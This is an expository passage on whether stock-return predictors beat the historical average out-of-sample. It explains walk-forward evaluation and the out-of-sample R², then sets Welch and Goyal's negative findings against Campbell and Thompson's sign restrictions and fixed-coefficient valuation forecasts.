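# Can anything beat the historical average? Out-of-sample tests of stock-return prediction and what they say about economic value

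## Why is the average past return the forecast to beat?

The equity premium, which economists also call the excess return, is the return on the stock market minus the return on short-term government bills over the same period. Investors earn it for holding something risky instead of something close to cash. In the United States it has been positive on average but has varied widely from year to year. People have tried to forecast it for about a century, at first with dividends and later with interest rates, company accounts and figures on household spending.

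An investor has to decide how much of her savings to hold in stocks for the coming year. The more she expects stocks to earn over bills, the more she will want to hold. She could use the average of all past annual excess returns as her forecast. This forecast, called the historical average, does not depend on present conditions. Or she could lower her expectation because, say, share prices are very high relative to dividends. For that she needs a rule that turns market conditions into a number, and some reason to think the number will be more accurate than the historical average. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, found that hardly any published rule had beaten the average. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that many do once the investor discards estimates that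 make no economic sense.

### What might predict the premium

The usual rule is a predictive regression, an equation that relates each period's premium to something the investor already knew one period earlier:

$$r_t = a + b\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the equity premium in period $t$, $x_{t-1}$ is the predictor, and $e_t$ is the part of the premium that the predictor doesn't explain. The intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ are unknown, so the forecaster estimates them from past data by least squares. If the slope is zero, the predictor doesn't help forecast the premium. The equation then reduces to a constant, and the natural estimate of that constant is the historical average.

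The oldest predictors are valuation ratios, which divide companies' dividends, earnings or book value by their share prices. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, treated these ratios as measures of fundamental value relative to price, so a high ratio indicates that stocks are cheap and future returns will be good. The ratios could also predict returns without any mispricing. Fama and French (1988), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, pointed out that when investors demand a high return, they pay less for the same dividends, which raises the ratio just before the high returns arrive.

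The next group, interest rates and spreads, includes the bill rate, the term spread (long-term minus short-term government yields) and the default spread (yields on risky corporate bonds minus yields on safe ones). These move with the business cycle, and Fama and French reported in *Business conditions and expected returns on stocks and bonds* (1989) that expected returns are lower when the economy is strong and higher when it is weak.

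Share issuance might predict returns because managers sell stock when they think it is overpriced. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, Baker and Wurgler measured equity as a share of all new equity and debt that firms issued from 1927 to 1996. The market's average return was 14 per cent after years when that share was in its lowest quarter and −6 per cent after years when it was in its highest. Household consumption might predict returns for a similar reason. In *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth and Expected Stock Returns*, Lettau and Ludvigson (1999) argued that people who expect high returns can afford to spend more today, so spending above its normal level relative to wealth and labour income should come before good years for stocks.

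### How the case for predictability grew

In the early 1970s, according to Cochrane's *Expected Returns in the Time Series and Cross Section*, most financial economists believed that stock returns were close to unpredictable, and that any pattern that seemed to predict them would either vanish on new data or cost too much to trade on. Research in the 1980s overturned this view, at least for long horizons. Fama and French found that dividend yields explained less than 5 per cent of the variance of monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25 per cent over two to four years. In Campbell and Shiller's data, which began in 1871, the dividend-price ratio explained 3.9 per cent of the variance of one-year returns after inflation and 26.6 per cent over ten years. Cochrane's figures for 1947 to 1996, using excess returns, are 15 per cent at one year and 60 per cent at five.

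Valuation ratios explain more of the variation in returns over longer horizons because the ratios move slowly. A ratio that is high this year will probably be high next year too, so its small effects on each year's return add up. Cochrane compares this to spring in Chicago, where the temperature rises by about a third of a degree a day. A forecast based on that trend explains almost none of the change from one day to the next but nearly all of the change from January to July. The five-year result therefore follows from the one-year result and hardly counts as separate evidence. Cochrane also acknowledges that the ratio moved so slowly after the war that the period supplies, in effect, three independent data points.

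Still, the view spread. By 2001 Lettau and Ludvigson were writing that it was "now widely accepted that excess returns are predictable", which Welch and Goyal later quoted to show the tone of the literature. Some doubters pointed to a statistical bias. A good month for stocks raises prices and so lowers the dividend-price ratio in the same month, and because the ratio changes slowly, this tends to make the estimated slope too high. Others suspected that researchers had tried many variables and published the ones that worked.

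A few studies had also tested forecasts on returns outside the estimation data. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2004), an early draft of their later article, lists three. Fama and French (1988) reported success, which Goyal and Welch attribute to a fortunate choice of period. Pesaran and Timmermann (1995) concluded that investors could have profited, especially in the volatile 1970s, but did not use the historical average as their benchmark. Bossaerts and Hillion (1999) studied 14 countries and reported failure, but their evaluation period was only about five years.

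### What an investor could have known

The percentages from the 1980s and 1990s are in-sample figures, meaning that the researcher estimated the regression and judged it on the same returns. Fama and French's data ran from 1927 to 1986. An investor in 1960 could not have used their regression, because its slope depended on 26 years of returns still to come. A positive in-sample fit is also easy to achieve. Least squares chooses the line that best fits the data, and a flat line at the average is one of the lines it can choose, so the fitted regression can never do worse than the average on those data, even if the predictor is irrelevant.

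The slope seems to change over time, so early and late investors may not even have been estimating the same thing. Van Nieuwerburgh and Koijen (2007), in *Financial Economics, Return Predictability, and Market Efficiency*, re-estimated the slope on the dividend-price ratio over successive 30-year periods of annual data and got values from zero to 0.5.

The remedy is to make the researcher work under the investor's conditions, judging each forecast out-of-sample, on returns that came after the data behind it. Doing this date by date is walk-forward evaluation. With the dividend-price ratio and monthly data, and a first forecast for January 1927, it goes like this:

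1. Take the data up to December 1926 and nothing later. Pair each month's excess return with the dividend-price ratio of the month before, and estimate the intercept and slope.
2. Put the ratio for December 1926 into the fitted equation. The result is the regression's forecast for January 1927.
3. Take the mean of all excess returns up to December 1926. This is the historical average's forecast for the same month.
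4. When January's return comes in, record the squared error of each forecast.
5. Add January to the data, estimate everything again, and forecast February.

Campbell and Thompson evaluated forecasts from 1927 to 2005, or 948 months for a predictor with a long enough record. Tests also have to account for when data became available. The government publishes each month's inflation figure only in the following month, so Welch and Goyal wait a month before using it. Revisions are harder to handle. Campbell and Thompson used consumption data that statisticians had revised in 2003, and conceded that investors may not have had those numbers at the time.

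In the steps above the past data form an expanding window, which keeps every observation and grows by one each time. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation as it takes in the newest. Both are in current use. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices* (2026) forecasts the daily premium from an expanding window that stops the day before each forecast, while *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) moves a window of 212 observations forward one period at a time to make 100 forecasts. A rolling window adapts faster if the true relation changes. The price is noisier estimates, since it throws data away. (Older papers, Goyal and Welch's among them, sometimes write "rolling" for a window that in fact expands.)

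### Keeping score

Walk-forward evaluation leaves two columns of squared errors. The mean of each column is that forecast's mean squared error, and the out-of-sample R² compares the two:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the regression's forecast and $\bar r_t$ the historical average's, both made before period $t$. A value of zero is a tie, and a positive value means that the regression had the smaller errors. Unlike the in-sample version it can be negative, with no lower limit, because nothing stops a regression from doing worse than the average on returns it has not yet met.

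Suppose the excess return is 8 per cent in one year, −4 per cent in the next and 10 per cent in the third.

| Year | Return | Average's forecast | Squared error | Regression's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | 5 | 81 | 3 | 49 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | | | 126 | | 69 |

The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 69/126, or about 45 per cent. Because squaring gives large errors the most weight, more than half of the regression's advantage comes from the second year, when both forecasts had the wrong sign but the regression missed by less.

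Nobody gets 45 per cent with real returns, and monthly values are usually below 1 per cent. Campbell and Thompson's highest value for a valuation ratio over their full sample is 0.97 per cent. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a later paper by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, has a table in which most of the monthly values are negative and the highest is 0.74 per cent.

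The score also depends on which average is the benchmark. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) computes its benchmark over a rolling window, using only the most recent returns. A short window gives a poor estimate of the long-run mean. If the benchmark were the mean of the last twelve months, a forecaster who knew the true long-run mean would score nearly 8 per cent without predicting any change in the premium.

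### Why the average is hard to beat

If returns are unpredictable, the best possible forecast is a constant equal to their true mean, and the historical average is the obvious estimate of that mean. A predictive regression therefore has to beat the historical average by enough to matter.

Beating the average is difficult mainly because returns are so noisy. Welch and Goyal put the mean equity premium from 1872 to 2005 at 4.85 per cent a year and its standard deviation at 17.79 per cent, so in a typical year even a very good forecast misses by far more than the whole premium. Suppose a predictor tracked real changes in the expected premium with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year, which would be large next to an average below 5. Even with its coefficients known exactly, it would explain only 3² divided by 17.79², or about 2.8 per cent of the variance. The rest is noise, which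 affects the predictor's forecast and the historical average alike.

Forecasters also have to estimate the coefficients, and the resulting estimation error grows with the number of parameters. A regression with a single predictor has two parameters, one more than the historical average. As a rule of thumb, the second adds about 1/n of the variance of returns to the mean squared error, where n is the number of past observations. After 20 years of monthly data that is 1/240, or roughly 0.4 per cent, about as much as a decent monthly predictor could be expected to remove. Campbell and Thompson note that a useless predictor should therefore be expected to do worse than the historical average, so even a tie is weak evidence that the predictor has some value.

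The average also draws on the longest record. Campbell and Thompson compute it from 1871, even when the rival predictor begins decades later, and call this "a real-world advantage" that a fair test should keep. The advantage is large because returns vary so much that a 20-year mean has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for the mean over all 134 years. Even after more than a century the average is imprecise, but much less so than an estimate based on a newer predictor's shorter record.

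### From accuracy to money

The investor in the opening example cares about squared errors only so far as they affect what she earns. She would use a forecast for market timing, which means holding more stocks when the forecast return is high and fewer when it is low. To judge the result, she needs measures that account for risk as well as return.

The simplest measure is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's mean excess return divided by its standard deviation. For holding the whole market since 1871, Campbell and Thompson report a ratio of 0.108 a month, or 0.374 a year. Welch and Goyal's mean and standard deviation imply only 0.27 a year, mostly because Welch and Goyal use continuously compounded returns. The mean of these returns is lower than the mean of simple returns by about half the variance, which here is about 1.6 percentage points.

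A Sharpe ratio does not determine how much risk to take, so for that the literature assumes a mean-variance investor, who values a portfolio at its expected return minus a penalty for variance. In the standard form, the penalty is half her risk aversion times the variance. Suppose her risk aversion is 3. If she sets her holdings by the historical average and earns 4 per cent a year over bills with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, the penalty is 2.16 points and the portfolio is worth 1.84 per cent a year to her. If a regression's forecasts would have earned her 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 13 per cent, that portfolio would have been worth about 2.46 per cent. The difference, roughly 0.6 per cent a year, is the certainty-equivalent gain, the highest yearly fee she would pay to use the regression's forecasts instead of the average. On savings of 100,000 dollars, that is about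 600 dollars a year before any extra trading costs.

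## Why did Welch and Goyal find that predictors fail?

Goyal and Welch first tested dividend ratios. In *Predicting the Equity Premium with Dividend Ratios* (2003), they reported that investors should have known even before the 1990s that these ratios had no predictive ability, and that any apparent success came from two years, 1973 and 1974. A 2004 draft also tested predictors based on interest rates, company accounts, share issuance and consumption. All but five of its more than fifty annual regressions did worse than the historical average, and Welch and Goyal concluded that "for all practical purposes, the equity premium has not been predictable".

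Campbell and Thompson disagreed, and each pair revised its paper in response to the other's before both appeared in 2008. Welch and Goyal's published article has two more years of data than their 2004 draft and several more predictors. Its main criticism is now that the regressions are unstable, meaning that the relations between predictors and returns have shifted over time, if they existed at all.

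### The design

The annual data run from 1872 to 2005. The United States had no short-term government debt before the 1920s, so Welch and Goyal estimated a bill rate for the early years from the rate on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. They tested sixteen predictors one at a time. They separately tested the consumption-wealth variable, a regression on many predictors at once, and a rule that switches between models. Each predictor enters when its record begins (1872 for dividends, 1920 for the bill rate, 1927 for share issuance), and the walk-forward forecasts start 20 years later. They repeated the tests with forecasts starting in 1965, and again without any data from before 1927. They also forecast monthly and five-year premiums.

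To judge whether a result could be luck, they used a bootstrap, which builds artificial histories out of pieces of the real one:

1. Assume that the predictor is useless, so that the premium is a constant plus noise. Let the predictor depend on its own previous value plus noise.
2. Estimate both equations on the real data and keep each year's two noise terms together as a pair.
3. Draw pairs at random, with replacement, until they make up a new history. Do this 10,000 times, and run the forecasting test on every history.
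4. Call the real result significant at the 5 per cent level if fewer than 5 per cent of the artificial histories produce one as good.

Keeping the pairs together gives the artificial histories the bias that doubters had pointed to, in which slow-moving ratios tend to get slopes that are too high, so a slope in the real data has to be larger than the bias alone would produce. A useless predictor should also be expected to lose to the average, and the bootstrap allows for this. A model can therefore lose by a little and still count as significant, as the dividend-price ratio did over five years with an out-of-sample R² of −1.19 per cent.

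### A plot of who is winning, and when

An out-of-sample R² boils decades of forecasts down to one number, so it can't distinguish a model that wins steadily from one that won once, long ago. Welch and Goyal therefore plotted the running total of the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors:

$$D_T = \sum_{t \le T} \left[(r_t - \bar r_t)^2 - (r_t - \hat r_t)^2\right]$$

As before, $\bar r_t$ is the historical average's forecast and $\hat r_t$ is the regression's. In the previous section's three-year example, the average's squared errors exceeded the regression's by 5, 32 and 20, so the line climbs from 5 to 37 to 57.

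A rising line means that the model is winning in that period, and a falling line means that the average is. The slope is what to look at. A line can sit far above zero because of gains made in the 1940s while the model has been losing for 30 years. The plot also makes it easy to change the date at which the scoring starts. To leave out year one of the example, redraw the zero line at 5, and the regression finishes 52 ahead instead of 57. (Changing the data used for estimation is another matter, and needs a new plot.)

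Welch and Goyal drew a second line for the in-sample regression. The gap between the two lines is roughly the accuracy lost by estimating the coefficients as the data arrive.

Welch and Goyal thought an investor should trust a predictor only if it met four conditions. It had to have a significant in-sample fit and a reasonable out-of-sample record. Its line also had to drift generally upwards, the drift could not come from one short or unusual episode, and it had to continue over the most recent decades.

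### The annual results

No predictor met all four conditions in annual data, and most met none. The table gives R² in per cent for six of the predictors.

| Predictor | Data from | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all years | In-sample, 1976–2005 | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 1872 | 0.49 | −2.06 | −4.80 | −15.14 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1872 | 1.08 | −1.78 | −2.08 | −5.98 |
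| Book-to-market ratio | 1921 | 3.20 | −1.72 | −12.37 | −29.31 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 1947 | 6.63 | −1.77 | −8.09 | −18.02 |
| Net share issuance | 1927 | 8.15 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −8.63 |
| Equity share of new issues | 1927 | 9.15 | 2.04 | −10.36 | −15.33 |

The investment-capital ratio compares business investment with the existing stock of capital, and net share issuance is measured relative to the value of the whole market. The figures include a small deduction for the number of coefficients, so the investment-capital ratio scores −1.77 even though its squared errors are slightly smaller than the historical average's. The in-sample figures for 1976 to 2005 can be negative because the regression is estimated on all years but scored only on the last 30.

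Twelve of the sixteen predictors, including the dividend-price and earnings-price ratios, were not significant even in-sample. The bill rate had an in-sample R² of 0.34 per cent and an out-of-sample R² of −3.37 per cent; the figures for the term spread were 0.16 and −2.42 per cent. Of the four predictors that were significant in-sample (the last four in the table), only Baker and Wurgler's equity share also beat the historical average significantly out-of-sample.

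Cochrane's 15 per cent for the dividend-price ratio differs so much from 0.49 largely because the two figures cover different dates. The ratio predicted best from the mid-1930s to the mid-1980s, and Cochrane's data, from 1947 to 1996, cover most of that period. The longer record adds a mildly bad spell before the Second World War and a very bad one from the mid-1990s. The start date of the forecasts can matter just as much. Welch and Goyal's ratio of ten-year average earnings to price had an out-of-sample R² of 2.12 per cent with forecasts starting in 1902 and −11.45 per cent with forecasts starting in 1965.

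### Two years in the 1970s

The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, during the recession that followed the rise in oil prices, and was back at 95 by June 1975. Squaring the forecast errors gives such episodes great weight. Suppose the premium in a crash year is −35 per cent, the historical average gives a forecast of 5 and a regression gives a forecast of 0. The squared errors are 1,600 and 1,225, so the regression gains 375. In an ordinary year with a premium of 10 per cent, the same two forecasts have squared errors of 25 and 100, so the regression loses 75, and its gain in one crash year offsets its losses in five ordinary years.

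Over half of the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample gain in its best period came from the oil shock, as did about half of the investment-capital ratio's. The equity share was statistically significant only because of the oil-shock years. Some predictors, such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by the price a year earlier), did not depend much on the shock.

It is unclear how much this should count against the models. Welch and Goyal saw a reason to discount the episode, since the good years were consecutive and part of a single event, not independent successes. But an investor could not have known in advance which years to leave out, and a model that forecasts well in a crisis is useful. Welch and Goyal also wondered whether economists would have been as willing to dismiss these years as unusual if the models had done badly in them.

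Welch and Goyal put more weight on the period from 1976 to 2005, for which every figure in the table is negative. That comparison is a little unfair, because it starts right after the best years of many of the models, and Welch and Goyal knew this when they chose it. When the forecasts start in 1965, and so include the oil shock, the equity share roughly ties with the historical average, but the dividend-price ratio still has an R² of −3.69 per cent, net share issuance −6.79 and the book-to-market ratio −12.71. So the poor later record does not depend entirely on the start date.

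### Using everything, or whatever has worked so far

A regression on many predictors at once, which economists call the kitchen sink, also forecast worse than the historical average. Its R² was 13.81 per cent in-sample and −139.03 per cent out-of-sample. Part of the second figure is a deduction for the large number of coefficients. Even without that deduction, the regression's root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error, a rough guide to the typical miss) was about 6 percentage points a year higher than the average's.

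Estimation error is the likely cause. The first forecasts used more than a dozen slopes estimated from about 20 annual observations. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, each slope adds about a twentieth of the variance of returns to the mean squared error, so together they add well over half. The rule understates the increase when there are nearly as many coefficients as observations.

Each year, the switching rule compares all $2^K$ combinations of the $K$ predictors and uses the model with the smallest accumulated forecast errors. It did well until 1976 and badly afterwards, with an out-of-sample R² of −22.50 per cent over all years and −43.40 per cent over the last 30. Models with good records in 1976 owed them largely to the oil shock, so choosing by past success probably meant choosing models just as they stopped working.

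### The variable that used later data

The consumption-wealth variable seemed to be the one exception. Its R² was 15.72 per cent in-sample and 16.78 per cent out-of-sample, and its out-of-sample R² was still 7.60 per cent over the last 30 years.

To build it, Lettau and Ludvigson first estimated the long-run relation between consumption, wealth and labour income. Leaving aside some terms for short-run changes, it is

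$$c_t = \alpha + \beta_a a_t + \beta_y y_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c_t$ is consumption, $a_t$ is wealth and $y_t$ is income. The predictor is then $c_t - \hat\beta_a a_t - \hat\beta_y y_t$.

Lettau and Ludvigson estimated the two $\hat\beta$ coefficients on the full sample, so the variable's value for 1970 depends on how people spent in the 1980s and 1990s. An investor in 1970 could not have calculated it. Their out-of-sample test re-estimated the slope between the variable and returns at each date, but it kept the same full-sample coefficients throughout.

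Welch and Goyal rebuilt the variable using only data up to each forecast date. Its out-of-sample R² fell from 16.78 to −4.33 per cent, and from 7.60 to −12.39 per cent over the last 30 years. The published version had reduced the root mean squared error by 1.61 percentage points a year, but the rebuilt one raised it by 0.14.

This does not prove that consumption is unrelated to expected returns. Cutting off the later data also makes the coefficients noisier, since the first estimates come from only about two decades of annual figures. Using the full sample is defensible for testing whether expected returns vary, because households may know their own spending plans without estimating anything, but it does not show that an outsider could have forecast the market.

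A milder kind of hindsight helps every predictor in the study. Welch and Goyal took their variables from published papers by researchers who had found them in much the same data. For example, Baker and Wurgler proposed the equity share in 2000, but its forecasts in the test begin in 1947. This hindsight made the test easier to pass, so the failures are stronger evidence against the predictors.

### Longer and shorter horizons

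The predictors did somewhat better at five-year forecasts. The investment-capital ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 12.99 per cent over the full period and 28.00 per cent over the last 30 years, mostly because it predicted the crash of 2000. At the end of 1997, the regression forecast −1 per cent in total for the next five years, the historical average forecast 31 per cent, and the outcome was −23 per cent. Even the rebuilt consumption-wealth variable beat the average, with an R² of 9.10 per cent. But consecutive five-year returns share four years, and the investment-capital forecasts cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods. Welch and Goyal called the investment-capital ratio promising but declined to endorse it. The switching rule had its worst result at this horizon, with an R² of about −14,500 per cent.

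In monthly data, without the restrictions Campbell and Thompson proposed, only the equity share both had a significant in-sample fit and beat the historical average out-of-sample.

### Unstable is not the same as unpredictable

Campbell and Thompson, as well as Cochrane, defended the regressions by arguing that a relation could be real and constant but so faint that an investor with a short data record would estimate it badly and forecast less accurately than the historical average. The out-of-sample test would then have weak statistical power, meaning that it would often miss an effect that exists.

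Welch and Goyal replied that estimation error doesn't fit the timing of the failures. If it were to blame, forecasts should be worst at the start, when there are few data, and improve as the record grows. They found that forecasts were good early and bad later. The in-sample regressions also do worse than the average from 1976 to 2005, even though they use the whole record, including those 30 years, so an investor's ignorance of the coefficients can't explain the failure.

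They also ran a stability test, which checks whether a model's squared errors accumulate at a steady rate. It rejected stability for every monthly model and for most annual ones. This is weaker evidence of shifting slopes than it seems, because Welch and Goyal reported in the 2004 draft that the same test on monthly data also rejected stability for the historical average, which has no slope. The test may have rejected stability simply because the volatility of returns changed.

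Welch and Goyal concluded that "most models seem unstable or even spurious". This is a more serious problem than low statistical power. If a relation is stable but hard to estimate, an investor can keep the model and wait for more data to improve the coefficient estimates. But if the relation has changed, the old data pull the estimates towards values that no longer hold, and a longer record may not help.

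It is also a different claim from the one in the 2004 draft. If the premium were unpredictable, the slope on every predictor would be zero in every period. An unstable slope could have been well above zero from 1945 to 1975 and close to zero later. Expected returns would then have varied, and a regression with fixed coefficients would have tracked them poorly. Welch and Goyal tested mostly linear regressions on variables already in the literature, and concluded that economists had yet to find a variable with robust forecasting power. They reserved judgement on the equity share. They advised waiting to judge any newer or more elaborate model until there were returns from after it was proposed. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) later repeated the exercise with 16 years of new returns in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*.

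## How did Campbell and Thompson beat the average?

Campbell and Thompson agreed that many ordinary predictive regressions had forecast badly, but objected that nobody would have acted on some of those forecasts. An investor would have overruled a regression that implied that stocks earn less when they are cheap, or that they would earn less than government bills. So Campbell and Thompson added restrictions to the test that do roughly the same thing.

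### The regressions without restrictions

Campbell and Thompson forecast the monthly excess return on the S&P 500 through the end of 2005, and gave each regression at least 20 years of data before its first forecast. They scored forecasts only from 1927 because reliable monthly returns that include dividends begin then. Monthly returns for earlier years have to be constructed by spreading less frequent dividend payments over the months, so they used those returns to estimate the regressions but not to judge them. The dividend-price ratio goes back to 1872, so its regression had more than 50 years of data before its first forecast. The book-to-market ratio begins only in 1926, so its forecasts start in 1946. The historical average always uses data going back to 1871.

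One of the twelve predictors, the smoothed earnings-price ratio, divides the average of the last ten years' inflation-adjusted earnings by the current price. Averaging helps because earnings can fall almost to zero in a recession, as they did in 1934 and 1992, and the ordinary ratio then moves sharply for reasons that have little to do with how expensive stocks are. For another predictor, the consumption-wealth variable, the regression includes consumption, wealth and labour income separately and re-estimates all three slopes at each date, so it uses no coefficients estimated from later data.

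Without restrictions, five of the twelve predictors beat the average in monthly data, and seven lost to it.

### Two rules about signs

Under the first rule, if the estimated slope has the opposite sign from the one theory implies, the investor sets it to zero and so forecasts with the historical average.

The early 1930s are the main example. The S&P index lost more than 70 per cent of its value in the four years to December 1932, and stocks became very cheap relative to earnings, which should have pointed to good returns. But the slope estimated from the data up to then was negative, so the regression would forecast a lower premium as stocks became cheaper. With an invented intercept of 10 per cent and slope of −0.8, for example, it would forecast a premium of 4.4 per cent at an earnings-price ratio of 7 per cent, and −2 per cent at a ratio of 15 per cent. An investor who thought that a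 high ratio meant cheap stocks would have blamed the negative slope on the short sample and used the historical average instead.

The second rule replaces any negative forecast of the premium with zero, because investors who dislike risk would not willingly hold stocks if they expected to earn more on bills. Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov (2013) call this a mild restriction in *Forecasting Stock Returns under Economic Constraints*, but note that it rules out the possibility that investors accept a low return on stocks because stocks protect them against losses elsewhere.

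For the dividend-price ratio, the slope rule matters in the 1930s and the forecast rule in the 1960s and 1990s, when the ratio was so low that the regression's forecasts fell below anything seen before. Campbell and Shiller had described the same problem in 2001, writing that "we cannot trust a linear regression line" when a predictor has moved that far outside its past range.

The table gives the monthly out-of-sample R², in per cent, for ten of the predictors.

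| Predictor | No restriction | Slope rule | Forecast rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bill rate | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
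| Term spread | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Inflation | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Share issuance | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36 | −1.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With both rules, eight of the twelve predictors beat the historical average and the book-to-market ratio ties with it. The rules almost never lower a predictor's score, and when they do, it falls by about 0.01 of a percentage point. The scores are still tiny, but Campbell and Thompson argue that they would have been worth money to an investor.

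They also forecast annual returns, making a new forecast each month for the following twelve months. The rules made little difference to the valuation ratios based on dividends and earnings. The dividend-price ratio had an R² of 5.53 per cent without the rules and 5.63 per cent with them, and the smoothed earnings-price ratio had 7.89 and 7.85 per cent. The rules helped more with the bill rate, whose R² rose from 5.54 to 7.47 per cent, and the book-to-market ratio, whose R² rose from −3.38 to 1.39 per cent. Forecasts based on share issuance and the consumption variables were less accurate than the historical average with or without the rules.

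The result for the dividend-price ratio is far better than the −2.06 per cent that Welch and Goyal reported for annual forecasts. Their test included forecasts from before 1927, when the ratio predicted returns rather badly. It also used one forecast a year and applied a penalty for the number of coefficients. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes, but the gap between the two results is larger than any improvement the sign rules produce for this predictor.

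### A forecast with no slope to estimate

With the sign rules, the investor still has to estimate the slope from noisy returns. For valuation ratios, Campbell and Thompson went further and took the whole forecasting equation from the Gordon growth model.

Suppose that stocks cost 100 dollars and will pay 4 dollars in dividends over the coming year, and that dividends grow by 3 per cent a year for ever. If the ratio of dividends to price stays the same, the price must also grow by 3 per cent a year. The investor then earns 4 per cent from dividends and 3 per cent from the rising price:

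$$R = \frac{D}{P} + G$$

where $R$ is the return, $D$ the dividend, $P$ the price and $G$ the growth rate.

Growth comes from the profits that companies keep. If they earn $E$ and pay out $D$, they retain a share $1 - D/E$ of their earnings and add it to book equity, the shareholders' capital in the companies' accounts. Let ROE be the return on equity, meaning earnings divided by book equity. Book equity then grows at the retained share times ROE. If the payout ratio $D/E$ and ROE are both constant, earnings and dividends grow at the same rate, so

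$$G = \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right)\text{ROE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{D}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right)\text{ROE}$$

If companies pay out half their earnings and have an ROE of 6 per cent after inflation, growth is 3 per cent, as in the example.

Since $D/P$ equals $D/E$ times $E/P$, the same forecast can start from the earnings-price ratio:

$$R = \frac{D}{E}\cdot\frac{E}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right)\text{ROE}$$

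This is a weighted average of the earnings-price ratio and ROE. If companies earn on new investment what shareholders require, so that ROE equals $R$, the formula reduces to $R = E/P$, so the forecast is the earnings-price ratio. A similar substitution gives a version for the book-to-market ratio.

Campbell (2007), in *Estimating the Equity Premium*, compares this approach to forecasting a bond's return from its yield instead of from its past returns. Assuming a payout of one half and an ROE of 6 per cent, he got a forecast for American stocks in the early 1980s of about 9 per cent a year after inflation. By 2000, after prices had risen much faster than earnings, the forecast was just above 4 per cent.

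To make the forecasts in real time, Campbell and Thompson combined the current valuation ratio with the average payout ratio since the start of the data and the average ROE over the previous ten years. The ROE figures start too late for forecasts before 1936, so until then they used past growth in earnings. The formula gives a return after inflation, from which they subtracted the long-run average real interest rate to forecast the premium. In regression terms, the intercept is fixed at zero and the slope on the formula's forecast at one, so the investor doesn't estimate any relation between past returns and past ratios.

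A slope of one means that when the dividend-price ratio rises by one percentage point, the forecast return does too. This is a compromise between larger and smaller responses. Ordinary regressions on twentieth-century data give a response several times as large, because high ratios have tended to fall back through rising prices, which gave investors a capital gain on top of the dividends. If a high ratio mostly reflected poor prospects for profits, the response should be smaller than one. One-for-one is about right if changes in the ratio are permanent and come from changes in the return that investors require. Campbell showed that a version of the formula still holds when the logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk, which is close to how it has behaved.

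### What fixing the coefficients achieved

Campbell and Thompson tested eleven versions: three plain valuation ratios, four ratios with the growth adjustment, and the same four with the real interest rate subtracted as well. They tried each with four degrees of restriction. The table gives the lowest and highest out-of-sample R² among the eleven, in per cent.

| Restriction | Monthly returns | Annual returns |
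|---|---|---|
| None | −0.66 to 0.32 | −3.53 to 7.89 |
| Both sign rules | −0.45 to 0.43 | −1.12 to 7.85 |
| Positive intercept, slope between 0 and 1 | −0.42 to 0.43 | −2.39 to 6.44 |
| Intercept 0, slope 1 | 0.24 to 0.97 | 1.85 to 7.99 |

With fixed coefficients, all eleven forecasts beat the average at both horizons. In monthly data each also beat its own unrestricted regression, but in annual data four did worse than theirs. The out-of-sample R-squared for the plain dividend-price ratio fell from 5.53 to 2.20 per cent. This makes sense because a forecast equal to the dividend-price ratio assumes that dividends don't grow.

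The plain smoothed earnings-price ratio has the highest monthly score, 0.97 per cent, which is slightly awkward for the theory. The ratio is supposed to forecast the return after inflation, but here it is used to forecast the return over bills, which should be lower by the real interest rate. Subtracting that rate, as the theory requires, reduced the monthly scores of all four growth-adjusted versions. Stocks did so well over the period that forecasts that were too high in theory may have been closer to actual returns. Campbell and Thompson mention in a footnote that another way of averaging past growth would have given higher forecasts and done better still in the late twentieth century.

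They also split the evaluation into three parts. The table gives monthly R² in per cent, with each unrestricted regression next to the version with fixed coefficients.

| Forecast | 1927–56, unrestricted | 1927–56, fixed | 1956–80, unrestricted | 1956–80, fixed | 1980–2005, unrestricted | 1980–2005, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.86 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.67 | −1.30 | −0.54 |
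| Earnings-price ratio | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.30 | −0.53 | 0.07 |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.51 | −1.06 | 0.01 |
| Smoothed ratio plus growth | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
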